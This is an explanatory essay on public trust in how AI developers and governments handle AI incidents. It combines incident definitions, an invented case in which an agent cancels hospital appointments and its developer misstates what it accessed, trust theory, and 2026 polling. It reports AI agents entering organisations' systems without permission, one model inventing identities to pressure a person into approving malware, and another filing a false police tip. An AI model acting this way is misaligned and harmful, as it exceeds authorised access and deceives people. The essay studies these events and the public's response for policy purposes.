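# Public trust in how governments and companies handle AI incidents, in fiction and in policy

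## AI incidents, those who handle them, and what trusting them means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes harm, or acts outside what its operators authorised. The company that built the system (the developer) holds most of the evidence, and outsiders can rarely inspect it. The public therefore has to rely on the developer, and on the government that oversees it, to learn what happened and whether it could happen again. Whether that reliance is sensible is a question for policy and an old theme in fiction. Novelists and film-makers imagined runaway machines, and officials who hide them, long before any developer had a real incident to report.

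Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged between July and October 2026 that their agents had reached real organisations' systems without permission. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many steps itself, such as running programs or using websites.) The targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Anthropic found three cases only after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and Google confirmed three of its own after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. In October India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, said that several AI providers had voluntarily reported agents inside Indian organisations' live systems. According to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential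 Data*, those organisations had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

### What counts as an incident, and what as an emergency

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly in how they treat harm that could have happened but did not. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reserves the word "incident" for actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm a "hazard", a term that includes near misses. It also defines two categories more severe than an ordinary incident, the serious incident (a death, for example) and the disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

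The wider usage is more helpful for judging how companies and governments behave, because the public can learn from a near miss about the people who handled it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. Under the OECD's definitions, this is arguably only a hazard. But anyone deciding how much to rely on Anthropic would want to know that it happened, and that nearly twelve weeks passed before the company disclosed it.

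An AI emergency is an AI incident that is still unfolding and calls for action before anyone has established the facts. Politicians also use the word more loosely. In December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared a national emergency over AI in general rather than a single event (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). "Loss of control" is a much narrower term. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. No event in the Associated Press timeline fits that definition.

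There is no agreed point at which an AI incident should trigger emergency measures. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for passing an incident from national to international handling. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but listing them does not set a threshold. For now, someone has to judge when to act, and the public has to trust that person's judgement as well as their honesty.

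The cause of an incident also matters. In an accident, nobody intends the harm and the system fails at its task, as when a program that reads medical scans misses a tumour. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the system helps, for example by writing letters for a fraudster that pass for a bank's. An unauthorised act by an agent fits neither description well, because nobody ordered the harmful step, yet the system may be doing its task quite effectively when it takes that step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions and counts loss of control as a malfunction, which would place most unauthorised acts beside accidents. GovAI's earlier *Thinking About Risks From AI* pointed to dangers that a division into accident and misuse does not capture, such as AI's possible effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence.

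Some people suspect that the word "accident" excuses negligent companies. Rohin Shah disagreed, at least about products, in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The phrase "the agent acted on its own" deserves the same suspicion as "accident". The Associated Press reported that industry critics attributed many of the 2026 cases to security lapses at the companies. A developer can at least point to an outside culprit after a misuse, but after an accident or an unauthorised act it is explaining its own work and has a motive to slant the explanation in its favour.

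### Who responds

The developer usually matters most, because it holds the records of what the system did and can often switch it off. The affected organisation, such as a hospital, bank or ministry, knows what damage it suffered, if it notices. Regulators have legal powers over a company or a sector. A government AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, tests advanced models but cannot fine anyone. Outside evaluators are private or non-profit groups that examine models and sometimes trace incidents. Transluce, a research lab, told the Canadian government in September 2026 that agents had tried to break into the national archives' website, although it could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI. Legislatures write the rules and can call witnesses.

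These roles overlap more than the list suggests. The UK institute was running the test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests that led to the breaches Google and Meta disclosed. An institute or evaluator that runs such a test is involved in the incident as well as reporting on it, and citizens who look to it for a neutral account should know that.

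It is also not obvious who should take charge. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that the developer notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate the emergency containment if appropriate. Existing law mostly covers only the reporting, which California, New York and the European Union now require. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergency planning, says that "reporting is not response" and that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

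### An invented incident, from detection to remedy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose scheme Gruetzemacher adapts, divides the handling of a computer security incident into preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Chinese emergency law also has four phases, which run from prevention to reconstruction. Both schemes are designed for responders, and neither has a phase named for telling the public. Dividing the process into detection, containment, notification, investigation, publication and remedy makes it easier to follow what a citizen can see.

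The following case is invented. A developer called Corvane tests a new agent by having it compile figures on hospital waiting times from public web pages. On 3 March, the agent enters without authorisation the booking system of a hospital group called Eastmoor and cancels 212 appointments.

*Detection.* Eastmoor's staff take the cancellations for a clerical error. Six days later, a Corvane engineer reading the test records notices what the agent did. Patients can see that their appointments were cancelled but have no reason to connect this with AI, and nobody else sees anything. If the engineer hadn't looked, no one would have known there had been an incident. The Indian organisations were in roughly the same position until the AI providers spoke up.

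*Containment.* Within an hour Corvane stops the agent, closes its route into Eastmoor's system and suspends similar tests. Again, outsiders see nothing. If the agent were still cancelling appointments, this would be an AI emergency, and somebody might have to take the whole booking system offline before knowing the cause. Patients would notice, but they would learn only that the system was down.

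*Notification.* Corvane tells Eastmoor on 11 March and the regulator three days later. The 212 patients may get a letter if Eastmoor decides to send one. Incident notifications seldom go to the general public. Under California's *SB 53*, for instance, reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the public records law.

*Investigation.* Corvane searches its own records. The regulator asks for copies, and an outside evaluator gets access to some of them. A citizen may hear about the inquiry and who is running it, but cannot tell whether the investigators have received everything they asked for. In this case, they have not received everything. When Corvane assured Eastmoor on 11 March that the agent had opened no patient files, its engineers already had a record showing that the agent had opened 1,900.

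On 2 June, three months after the event, Corvane posts the first public account of what happened on its website, written by the party with the most to lose from it. Similar delays occur in reality. OpenAI's reporting page listed 19 incidents by the autumn of 2026, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian report in Financiarul that relies on *Fortune*, notes that months passed before the company identified or published them. Such a delay does not prove concealment, since a company cannot publish what it has not yet found, but outsiders cannot easily tell late discovery from deliberate delay.

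*Remedy.* Corvane pays for extra clinics at Eastmoor and changes its testing rules, and the regulator imposes a fine. Citizens can see the fine and perhaps the payment, but only a failure would show them whether the new testing rules work.

### What trust consists of

Trust here means the willingness to rely on someone whose conduct one cannot check. This definition comes from organisational research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something important to the one who trusts, whether or not the one who trusts can monitor or control the outcome. The last condition makes the definition useful here. A lecture on the University of Cambridge website similarly states that we do not need to trust where we have guarantees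 or proofs.

The definition also distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability, which can resemble it. People cooperate with those they distrust when a third party would punish a refusal, so if Eastmoor handed its records to Corvane under a regulator's order, that would not show whether Eastmoor trusted Corvane. For predictability, Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict the reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves.

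Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier work and reduced a long list of factors that make someone willing to rely on another party, such as Corvane, to three. *Ability* is skill within a particular domain. *Benevolence* is the extent to which people believe that the other party wants to do them good, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* is the perception that the other party keeps to principles that the person trusting it finds acceptable. A company that consistently put profit above everything else would therefore lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who did not accept that principle.

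All three concern what people perceive. Trustworthiness means actually being competent, honest and concerned for those who rely on you, whether or not they believe you are. Corvane's reputation could be much better or much worse than it deserves.

A company can also meet one of the three grounds for trust and fail another. Corvane does well on ability, at least in containment, since its engineers stopped the agent within an hour of finding the problem. It fails on integrity because it told Eastmoor that the agent had opened no patient files when its own records showed the opposite. If Corvane had told the truth at once but needed three weeks to stop the agent, it would have kept its integrity, but a sensible hospital would still keep its agents out. If it had acted quickly and truthfully but declined to help trace the 212 patients, because no law obliged it to and the work was expensive,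 it would have failed on benevolence. Mayer and colleagues hold that a perceived lack of any of the three can undermine trust, but they treat each as a matter of degree and do not say how low one can fall before the others no longer sustain trust.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of doubt may do nothing for another. IPS Journal compares trust in AI with trust in vaccines. Most people cannot evaluate a clinical trial or a safety claim about a language model, so they judge the institutions instead. Many vaccine sceptics believe that drug companies put profit before safety, which is a doubt about benevolence. They also believe that the industry has captured its regulators and that nobody discloses side effects honestly, which are chiefly doubts about integrity. These doubts have little to do with scientific skill. If distrust of AI developers has similar causes,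 better engineering alone will not remove it.

Mayer and colleagues built their model for two particular people at work, such as an employee and a manager. A citizen has no comparable relationship with a developer, so the model should be applied here with caution. They expected integrity to matter most early on, before the two people know each other, and benevolence to matter more as they continue to deal with each other. If this extends to the public, which is a guess, most citizens would stay at the early stage permanently, and their trust would depend largely on whether a company's statements match what later comes out. The model also includes people's general propensity to trust, so two readers may both understand Corvane's June account correctly and still reach different verdicts.

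### Why more trust is the wrong aim

In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that people should place and refuse trust intelligently, giving more to the trustworthy and none to the untrustworthy. Companies and ministers often talk of "rebuilding trust" as if more trust were always better. O'Neill disagreed. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life", she said, citing the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff as an example of too much trust.

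If Corvane's June account persuades its readers but leaves out the 1,900 patient files, a survey taken the next week would show trust going up. The public would be worse off, because patients would be relying on a company that had deceived them. By the same reasoning, a fall in trust can be good if the evidence warrants it. The handbook chapter *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) defends warranted distrust of institutions that do not adopt policies to become trustworthy and reliably signal that they are. It treats such distrust as especially relevant for groups that have historically been oppressed.

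Citizens cannot place trust intelligently if they see as little as they do in the Corvane case. O'Neill's argument therefore puts the burden on those who want to be relied on to supply evidence that outsiders can use. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a public lecture at Gresham College, makes a similar claim about auditing. A good audit can reveal untrustworthiness as readily as trustworthiness, so it gives people reasons to grant or refuse trust. An inquiry that could only reassure people would not give them such reasons.

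### Legitimacy, with and without trust

Those who handle an AI incident may also have to give orders, so their legitimacy matters. An authority can be called legitimate because people accept its decisions even when they dislike them, or because people have good reason to do so, whether or not they do. For the sociologist Max Weber, an authority was legitimate when the people under it believed they ought to obey. The psychologist Tom Tyler studied how this belief arises. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents, he found that how obliged people felt to obey an authority depended heavily on whether they thought its procedures were fair, and not only on whether it decided in their favour.

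The political theorist David Beetham, in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), objected that belief is not enough to make power legitimate, since a good publicity campaign might then create legitimacy out of nothing. He argued that power is legitimate when it follows established rules, when those rules can be justified by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and when there is evidence of consent. Surveys can measure legitimacy in Weber's and Tyler's sense, but assessing it in Beetham's sense requires an argument about the rules.

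People can trust an authority that lacks legitimacy in the justified sense. Suppose the evaluator in the Corvane case has an excellent reputation and orders every hospital in the country to disconnect Corvane's products. Many hospitals might comply, and they might be wise to, but no rule gives the evaluator that power and no hospital can appeal. Sanders's declaration is a real example. A voter may trust him entirely, but only the president has the power to declare a national emergency, as Gioino pointed out.

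People may also comply with an authority whose expertise they doubt. Doctors who think a regulator's staff know little about AI may still disconnect the products when it orders them to, because the proper body decided by a known procedure, under a statute and with a right of appeal. Proposals for emergency powers rely on this possibility. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a plan that the California governor's administration published in November 2026. The plan, which is not law, would let state officials halt a model at once on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat. The developer could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to lift it once the danger had passed. Such safeguards give sceptics some reason to comply even if they doubt the officials' judgment. Chatham House, the London institute for international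 affairs, argues that in a crisis decisions can be quick where people recognise an authority as legitimate, and that responses fragment or stall where they contest it.

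## How far the public trusts AI developers and governments

Most Americans doubt that AI companies will act responsibly, and slightly more doubt that their government can regulate AI well. Yet most also want the government to have more power over the companies. Pollsters found both attitudes repeatedly in 2026, but they seldom asked how people expect companies or officials to handle an AI incident. Their results are closer to a measure of how much the public would have trusted a company like the fictional Corvane on the day its engineer found the cancelled appointments.

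### AI, its makers and its regulators

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024.

People judge AI itself separately from its developers and from governments. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports telephone interviews with 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March. About 76% thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, yet 51% had used AI to research a topic. Both can be true because someone who checks a chatbot's answer against another source is using the chatbot without trusting it, at least if trust means relying on what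 one cannot check. The public has no second source for checking a company's account of its own incident.

Reports of surveys often fail to distinguish between these objects of trust. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Among adults under 30, the share answering "none at all" rose from 29% to 41% in a year. When unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026) reported Gallup figures with the same two percentages, it described them as complete distrust of AI. That description would misrepresent a young person who likes the technology but dislikes how employers use it.

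People express the least trust in AI developers when pollsters ask about the companies' leaders. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% had a lot. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether each of nine named leaders would handle AI responsibly. Distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company.

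People seem to judge a company less harshly when they know its products. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's press release, describes a survey of 1,566 registered voters from 2 to 4 May. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively by an average margin of 20 points, and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI negatively by 20 to 42 points. But 59% chose none or were unsure when asked which of the eight they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, and Google led with only 10%. Goodwill toward Google as a search company evidently does not lead many voters to trust it with AI. Veleonis has an interest in this finding because it sells advice to companies that lack public trust, but Quinnipiac has no such interest and its results point the same way.

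The model of Mayer and colleagues based trust on ability, benevolence and integrity, but no pollster measured all three for AI developers. The available answers mostly concern motives. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 5% believed that the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 47% believed they did not, and 46% said they did not know enough to judge. Among those who claimed to know a great deal about AI, 64% said the leaders of its development did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who claimed to know hardly anything.

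Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found similar suspicion among 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. When asked about rules that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the rules were designed primarily to benefit the companies, and 9% primarily to protect the public. These doubts concern the companies' benevolence and perhaps their integrity. They suggest that a developer which proves after an incident that it stopped an agent within the hour will not have addressed many people's concerns.

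Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He thought people suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to exploit them, and that no publicity campaign would change their minds. As the head of an AI company, Amodei has an interest in dating the problem to before his company existed, but Văn Hóa's *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động của Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a Vietnamese report on American polls, gives his view some support. Gallup found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in large technology companies was 24% in 2020 and later reached 41%.

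Doubt about the government has more to do with politics. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About four in ten Americans trusted neither the Democratic nor the Republican Party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI. Disapproval of a president doesn't necessarily mean distrust of a regulator's inspectors, and pollsters have reported much less about the agencies that would receive incident reports than about presidents and parties.

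Almost none of these questions are about how an incident is handled. In November, YouGov asked about the leaders of major AI companies in *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), and the words "in general" invite an overall impression. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) comes closer, since its list of favourable statements about AI companies includes "They respond quickly when their products cause harm". The most positive associations it found were with access to information and scientific research. Survey results on general trust cannot rule out that people with a low opinion of a company still expect it to report a breach promptly, if only because the law requires it.

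Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of people in the UK had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies. The figure was lower for energy utilities (54%) and arms manufacturers (52%), and higher for social media companies (64%). Daily users of AI were the only group in which favourable opinions (41%) outnumbered unfavourable ones (34%), while 76% of people who had never used it were unfavourable. Exposure to AI may change opinions, as TechRadar suggested, but people who dislike the companies may also avoid their products, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

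Confidence in governments varies more from country to country than support for regulation itself. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) cites a KPMG study of 17 countries in which 71% of respondents thought AI regulation necessary. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86% in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore, against 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in the UK. These figures predate the incidents of 2026 by three years, and people in countries where criticising the government is risky may overstate their confidence to interviewers. The American figure also differs from Pew's result. Pew, using different wording in a different year, found that about two thirds lacked confidence.

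### Whether the incidents of summer 2026 lowered trust

Trust might be expected to fall after several developers admitted to the break-ins by their agents. Three surveys have an earlier reading to compare with one taken during or after the summer. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the latest round of a Reuters/Ipsos series, an online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Quinnipiac repeated one of its March questions in September. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a panel survey in which the centre interviewed largely the same people in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July.

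| Survey | Statement | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% (February–March) | 39.5% (June–July) |
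| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% (February–March) | 67.9% (June–July) |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose 3 points from August to September, but the rise is too small to rely on. The September figure was the highest since the series began in March, and the only one of the four that could be read as a reaction to the summer's news. The September poll had a margin of error of plus or minus 3 percentage points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2 points, so the rise could come entirely from who happened to answer each time.

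Responses to Quinnipiac's question moved slightly the other way. The big change in that series came earlier, when the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The incidents of the following summer could not have caused that rise because they were not yet public, but comparing only the April 2025 and September 2026 figures could suggest that they did.

Annenberg's design is the strongest of the three because 1,241 people answered in both rounds, so the centre could measure how each person's answers changed. Neither of the two AI questions in the table showed a statistically significant change. But opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%, with a similar change among people interviewed twice, so the survey could detect shifts in opinion over four months. However, interviews ended on 19 July, before most of the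 summer's disclosures, so the second round is better used as a baseline than as a measure of their effect.

A more basic problem is that none of the four rows measures trust in a developer or a government. A person might conclude from the summer's news that AI is more dangerous than they thought and that OpenAI was honest to admit it. Another might think AI will do a great deal of good even though the companies developing it deserve no trust. The questions closest to trust have figures from only before or only after the summer. Pew asked about confidence in companies and the government in February and has no later figure, while Quinnipiac asked about trust in company leaders in September and reported no comparable figure in March.

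Steady totals can also hide large movements. In Pew's data, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Distrust of companies stayed at 59% overall although Democrats had become more doubtful and Republicans less so. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an even neater exchange. Its researchers surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. Overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46%, barely changed since late 2024. Among Democrats it had fallen from 56% to 44%, and among Republicans it had risen from 45% to 56%. (The sample consisted of online volunteers chosen to fit quotas, so the exact levels deserve less weight than the reversal.)

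The most likely explanation for the reversal is the change of president in January 2025, since supporters of the party in power tend to think better of what the government oversees. This is an inference that the two surveys do not test. If it is right, different groups of people would trust the handling of an incident under different presidents, even if the handling were the same.

Americans' trust in government information also fell on subjects unrelated to AI. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults from 29 July to 10 August, 16% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care, down from 26% in 2024. The share fell from 25% to 15% for jobs and unemployment, and from 21% to 12% for the environment. If trust in official statements about AI also fell between late 2024 and late 2026, the fall would have to be larger than these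 to suggest a cause specific to AI.

People who became more worried in September may also have been reacting to other AI news. That month a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly over fears for humanity's survival, and AI companies themselves called for a slowdown. The Straits Times reports that 69% of respondents had followed the news of those calls. To isolate the effect of an incident, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same developer before and after the disclosure, and compare those who had heard of it with similar people who had not. They could also show randomly chosen groups different accounts of one incident. The first method would capture real events, but people who follow AI news differ from those who don't, which complicates the comparison. Random assignment solves that problem but measures reactions to a text read in a survey.

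So far, the polls give no good evidence on whether the summer's incidents lowered trust. A fall may also have been hard to detect because trust was already so low, and people who already had no trust in the leaders of AI companies could not report less.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to win

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) describes an asymmetry principle, according to which people lose trust more easily than they gain it, so one bad episode can undo years of good conduct. If this holds for AI, a developer that mishandles one incident cannot expect to repair the damage by handling the next one well.

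Slovic's evidence came from 103 college students. He gave them 45 invented news events about the management of a large nuclear power plant in their community. Some were meant to raise trust, such as the plant reporting no safety problems in the past year, and others to lower it, such as plant officials covering up a potential safety problem. The students said whether each event would increase or decrease their trust in the management, then rated the strength of the effect from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful).

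The bad news had much stronger effects than the good news. The students gave the management little credit for a clean record or for good behaviour in general. The only favourable event with a substantial impact was the creation of an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal authority to shut the plant down if they believed it was unsafe.

Slovic offered several reasons for the asymmetry. A failure is usually a specific event, such as an accident or a lie, while safe operation consists of many days on which nothing happens. People also give bad events more weight and tend to find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust then persists because people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret whatever it does with suspicion. These reasons fit AI incidents quite well, since an AI agent's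 safe operation doesn't make the news.

The study is limited because students predicted their own reactions to hypothetical events, and people are not always good at such predictions. The comparison between good and bad news may also have been uneven, since a cover-up is more serious and specific than a year without reported problems. Showing that bad news in itself has more force would require events matched for seriousness and detail. This is difficult because it is unclear what the exact opposite of a cover-up would be.

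Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon raised a deeper objection in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004). They surveyed about 400 people in Britain on genetically modified food and, like Slovic, found that bad news affected trust more than good news. But British opinion of such food was already mostly negative, so the result could mean either that bad news has more effect on everyone or that people give more weight to news that agrees with what they already think. When Poortinga and Pidgeon compared people with different attitudes, those with clear views for or against genetically modified food tended to interpret events in line with those views. This suggests that the asymmetry depends partly on people's existing attitudes and not only on whether the news is good or bad.

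If Slovic is right, a developer's main task is to avoid failures, because each one destroys more trust than any later success can restore. If prior attitudes matter as much as Poortinga and Pidgeon suggest, the same disclosure will confirm one reader's belief that the company is reckless and another's that it is candid, and neither will change their mind much. The people whose trust could still change would mostly be those without a settled view, and there may be many of them. During a dispute between the US government and Anthropic over suspending a model, Verasight asked respondents which of the two they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe. About 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

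The 2026 polls do not settle whether Slovic or Poortinga and Pidgeon are right. The public already distrusted AI companies and barely reacted to more bad news, as Poortinga and Pidgeon would predict, but the same pattern would appear if most people had not heard the news. Gallup's series gives a little support to each side. The share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. The improvement ended abruptly, as Slovic might have predicted, yet trust in 2026 was still somewhat higher than in 2023 or 2024. The prior attitudes that filter the news can also change fairly quickly, as Democrats' lack of confidence in government regulation of AI grew by 20 points in two years.

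### Why people who distrust the government want it to have more power

In Verasight's June survey, 80% of adults supported giving the federal government the power to stop companies from releasing an AI system that proves risky. Four months earlier, Pew had found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Distrust and support for federal regulation both predate the incidents of 2026. In a July 2023 poll reported by Axios, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 56% supported a federal agency to do it. The poll's sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, favours a cautious approach to AI.

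Of the 1,566 voters in Veleonis, 58% favoured more federal regulation and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. Since these shares add up to 141%, at least 41% of the voters held both views. The puzzle therefore does not come from comparing surveys that reached different people.

In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), an economics paper unrelated to AI, Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer proposed an explanation for a pattern across countries. Governments tend to regulate more heavily where fewer people say that most others can be trusted. This seems odd if one assumes that citizens must trust the state before giving it power.

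Aghion and colleagues explain the oddity with a model in which some people are civic and others are not. When people who are not civic run businesses, they harm everyone else, for instance by polluting. Citizens can vote to restrict business, but the officials who enforce the restrictions may be corrupt and demand bribes. Citizens vote against regulation when they expect most business owners to behave well, because it would bring little except bribes. If they expect owners to behave badly, they prefer corrupt regulation to none, because even a corrupt official limits the harm. Aghion and colleagues concluded that people in low-trust countries want more regulation even though they know their government is corrupt. They also argued that regulation discourages people from becoming civic, so a society can get stuck with low trust and heavy regulation.

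Applied to AI, this explanation requires that people trust the government more than the companies, even if they trust neither much. When Verasight asked people to choose between the two, more sided with the government. Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% chose the government and 16% the companies, with 35% unsure. In the question about Anthropic's model, 30% trusted the government more and 14% the company. Pew's figures seem to contradict this, because more people lacked confidence in the government (67%) than in companies (59%). But Pew asked about two different tasks, and a person may think it quite likely that a company will behave well and still think its regulator useless.

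Which overseer the public appears to prefer depends on how a survey divides the options. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey that asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). But the survey split support for government among three options, which together had 61%, more than twice the industry's share.

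The explanation also implies that those who distrust companies most should want regulation most. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September, says that people tend to doubt that AI companies will manage the technology responsibly by themselves, and that this doubt leads to a wider call for government restrictions. That causal link is the pollsters' interpretation, since a single survey shows only that the two opinions occur together.

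Comparing the parties gives a rough check on the theory. In Pew's survey, 65% of Democrats doubted the companies, compared with 53% of Republicans. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 88% of Democrats thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 59% of Republicans. Both gaps fit the theory, but the Quinnipiac gap may mostly reflect views of the Republican administration then in office, since saying the government does too little also criticizes the administration, rather than how much regulation people want. When Rutgers asked a question less tied to the government of the day, whether AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, the gap was smaller, at 62% to 57%.

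Another, simpler explanation of the puzzle is that people who lack confidence in the government to regulate effectively may just expect it to do too little. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed for the story in the Los Angeles Times, said that officials were going to let the companies "do whatever they want". Someone with that complaint has no reason to oppose stronger powers. Support for stronger powers is harder to reconcile with a fear that officials would abuse them or use them to favour particular companies. Pew's question counts both views as a lack of confidence, so its totals cannot separate them.

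Aghion and colleagues' theory has limits when applied to AI. They mostly measured trust in other people in general, rather than trust in a handful of very large companies. Their evidence on regulation concerned ordinary economic rules, such as how many procedures someone must complete to open a business, rather than emergency orders. The theory also assumes that corrupt officials still restrain businesses to some extent. If people came to believe that AI companies had completely captured the regulator, then under the theory they would have no reason to want it to have more power, since that power would no longer protect anyone. The polls do not show whether many Americans believe this.

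People may also want a check on power rather than government control in particular. Verasight found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 89% for making companies disclose the results of safety tests, compared with 80% for a federal power to block. Quinnipiac's September survey found 86% in favour of making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In the CNBC and Generation Lab poll of young adults, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules and 36% preferred an independent expert body. Slovic's students showed a similar preference in their strong response to a citizens' board that could close the plant.

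None of these answers amounts to a mandate for emergency authority. Respondents can support a regulation in a survey without facing its consequences, and few will have considered who would run the review or how a mistaken order would affect a hospital that depends on the system. Verasight's question about blocking a release described a system "found to pose a risk", which assumes that somebody has already established the danger. In an AI emergency this would not yet have happened, and the public would have to rely on the judgement of officials whom two thirds of Americans doubt.

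## Secrecy and cover-up

People who handle an AI incident will have reasons not to tell everyone what they know right away. Secrecy may protect other people's safety or privacy, or only the reputation of whoever is keeping quiet. Outsiders see the same silence in both cases, so a public that already doubts both the companies and the officials who oversee them needs a way to tell acceptable secrecy from a cover-up.

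### Three ways of withholding

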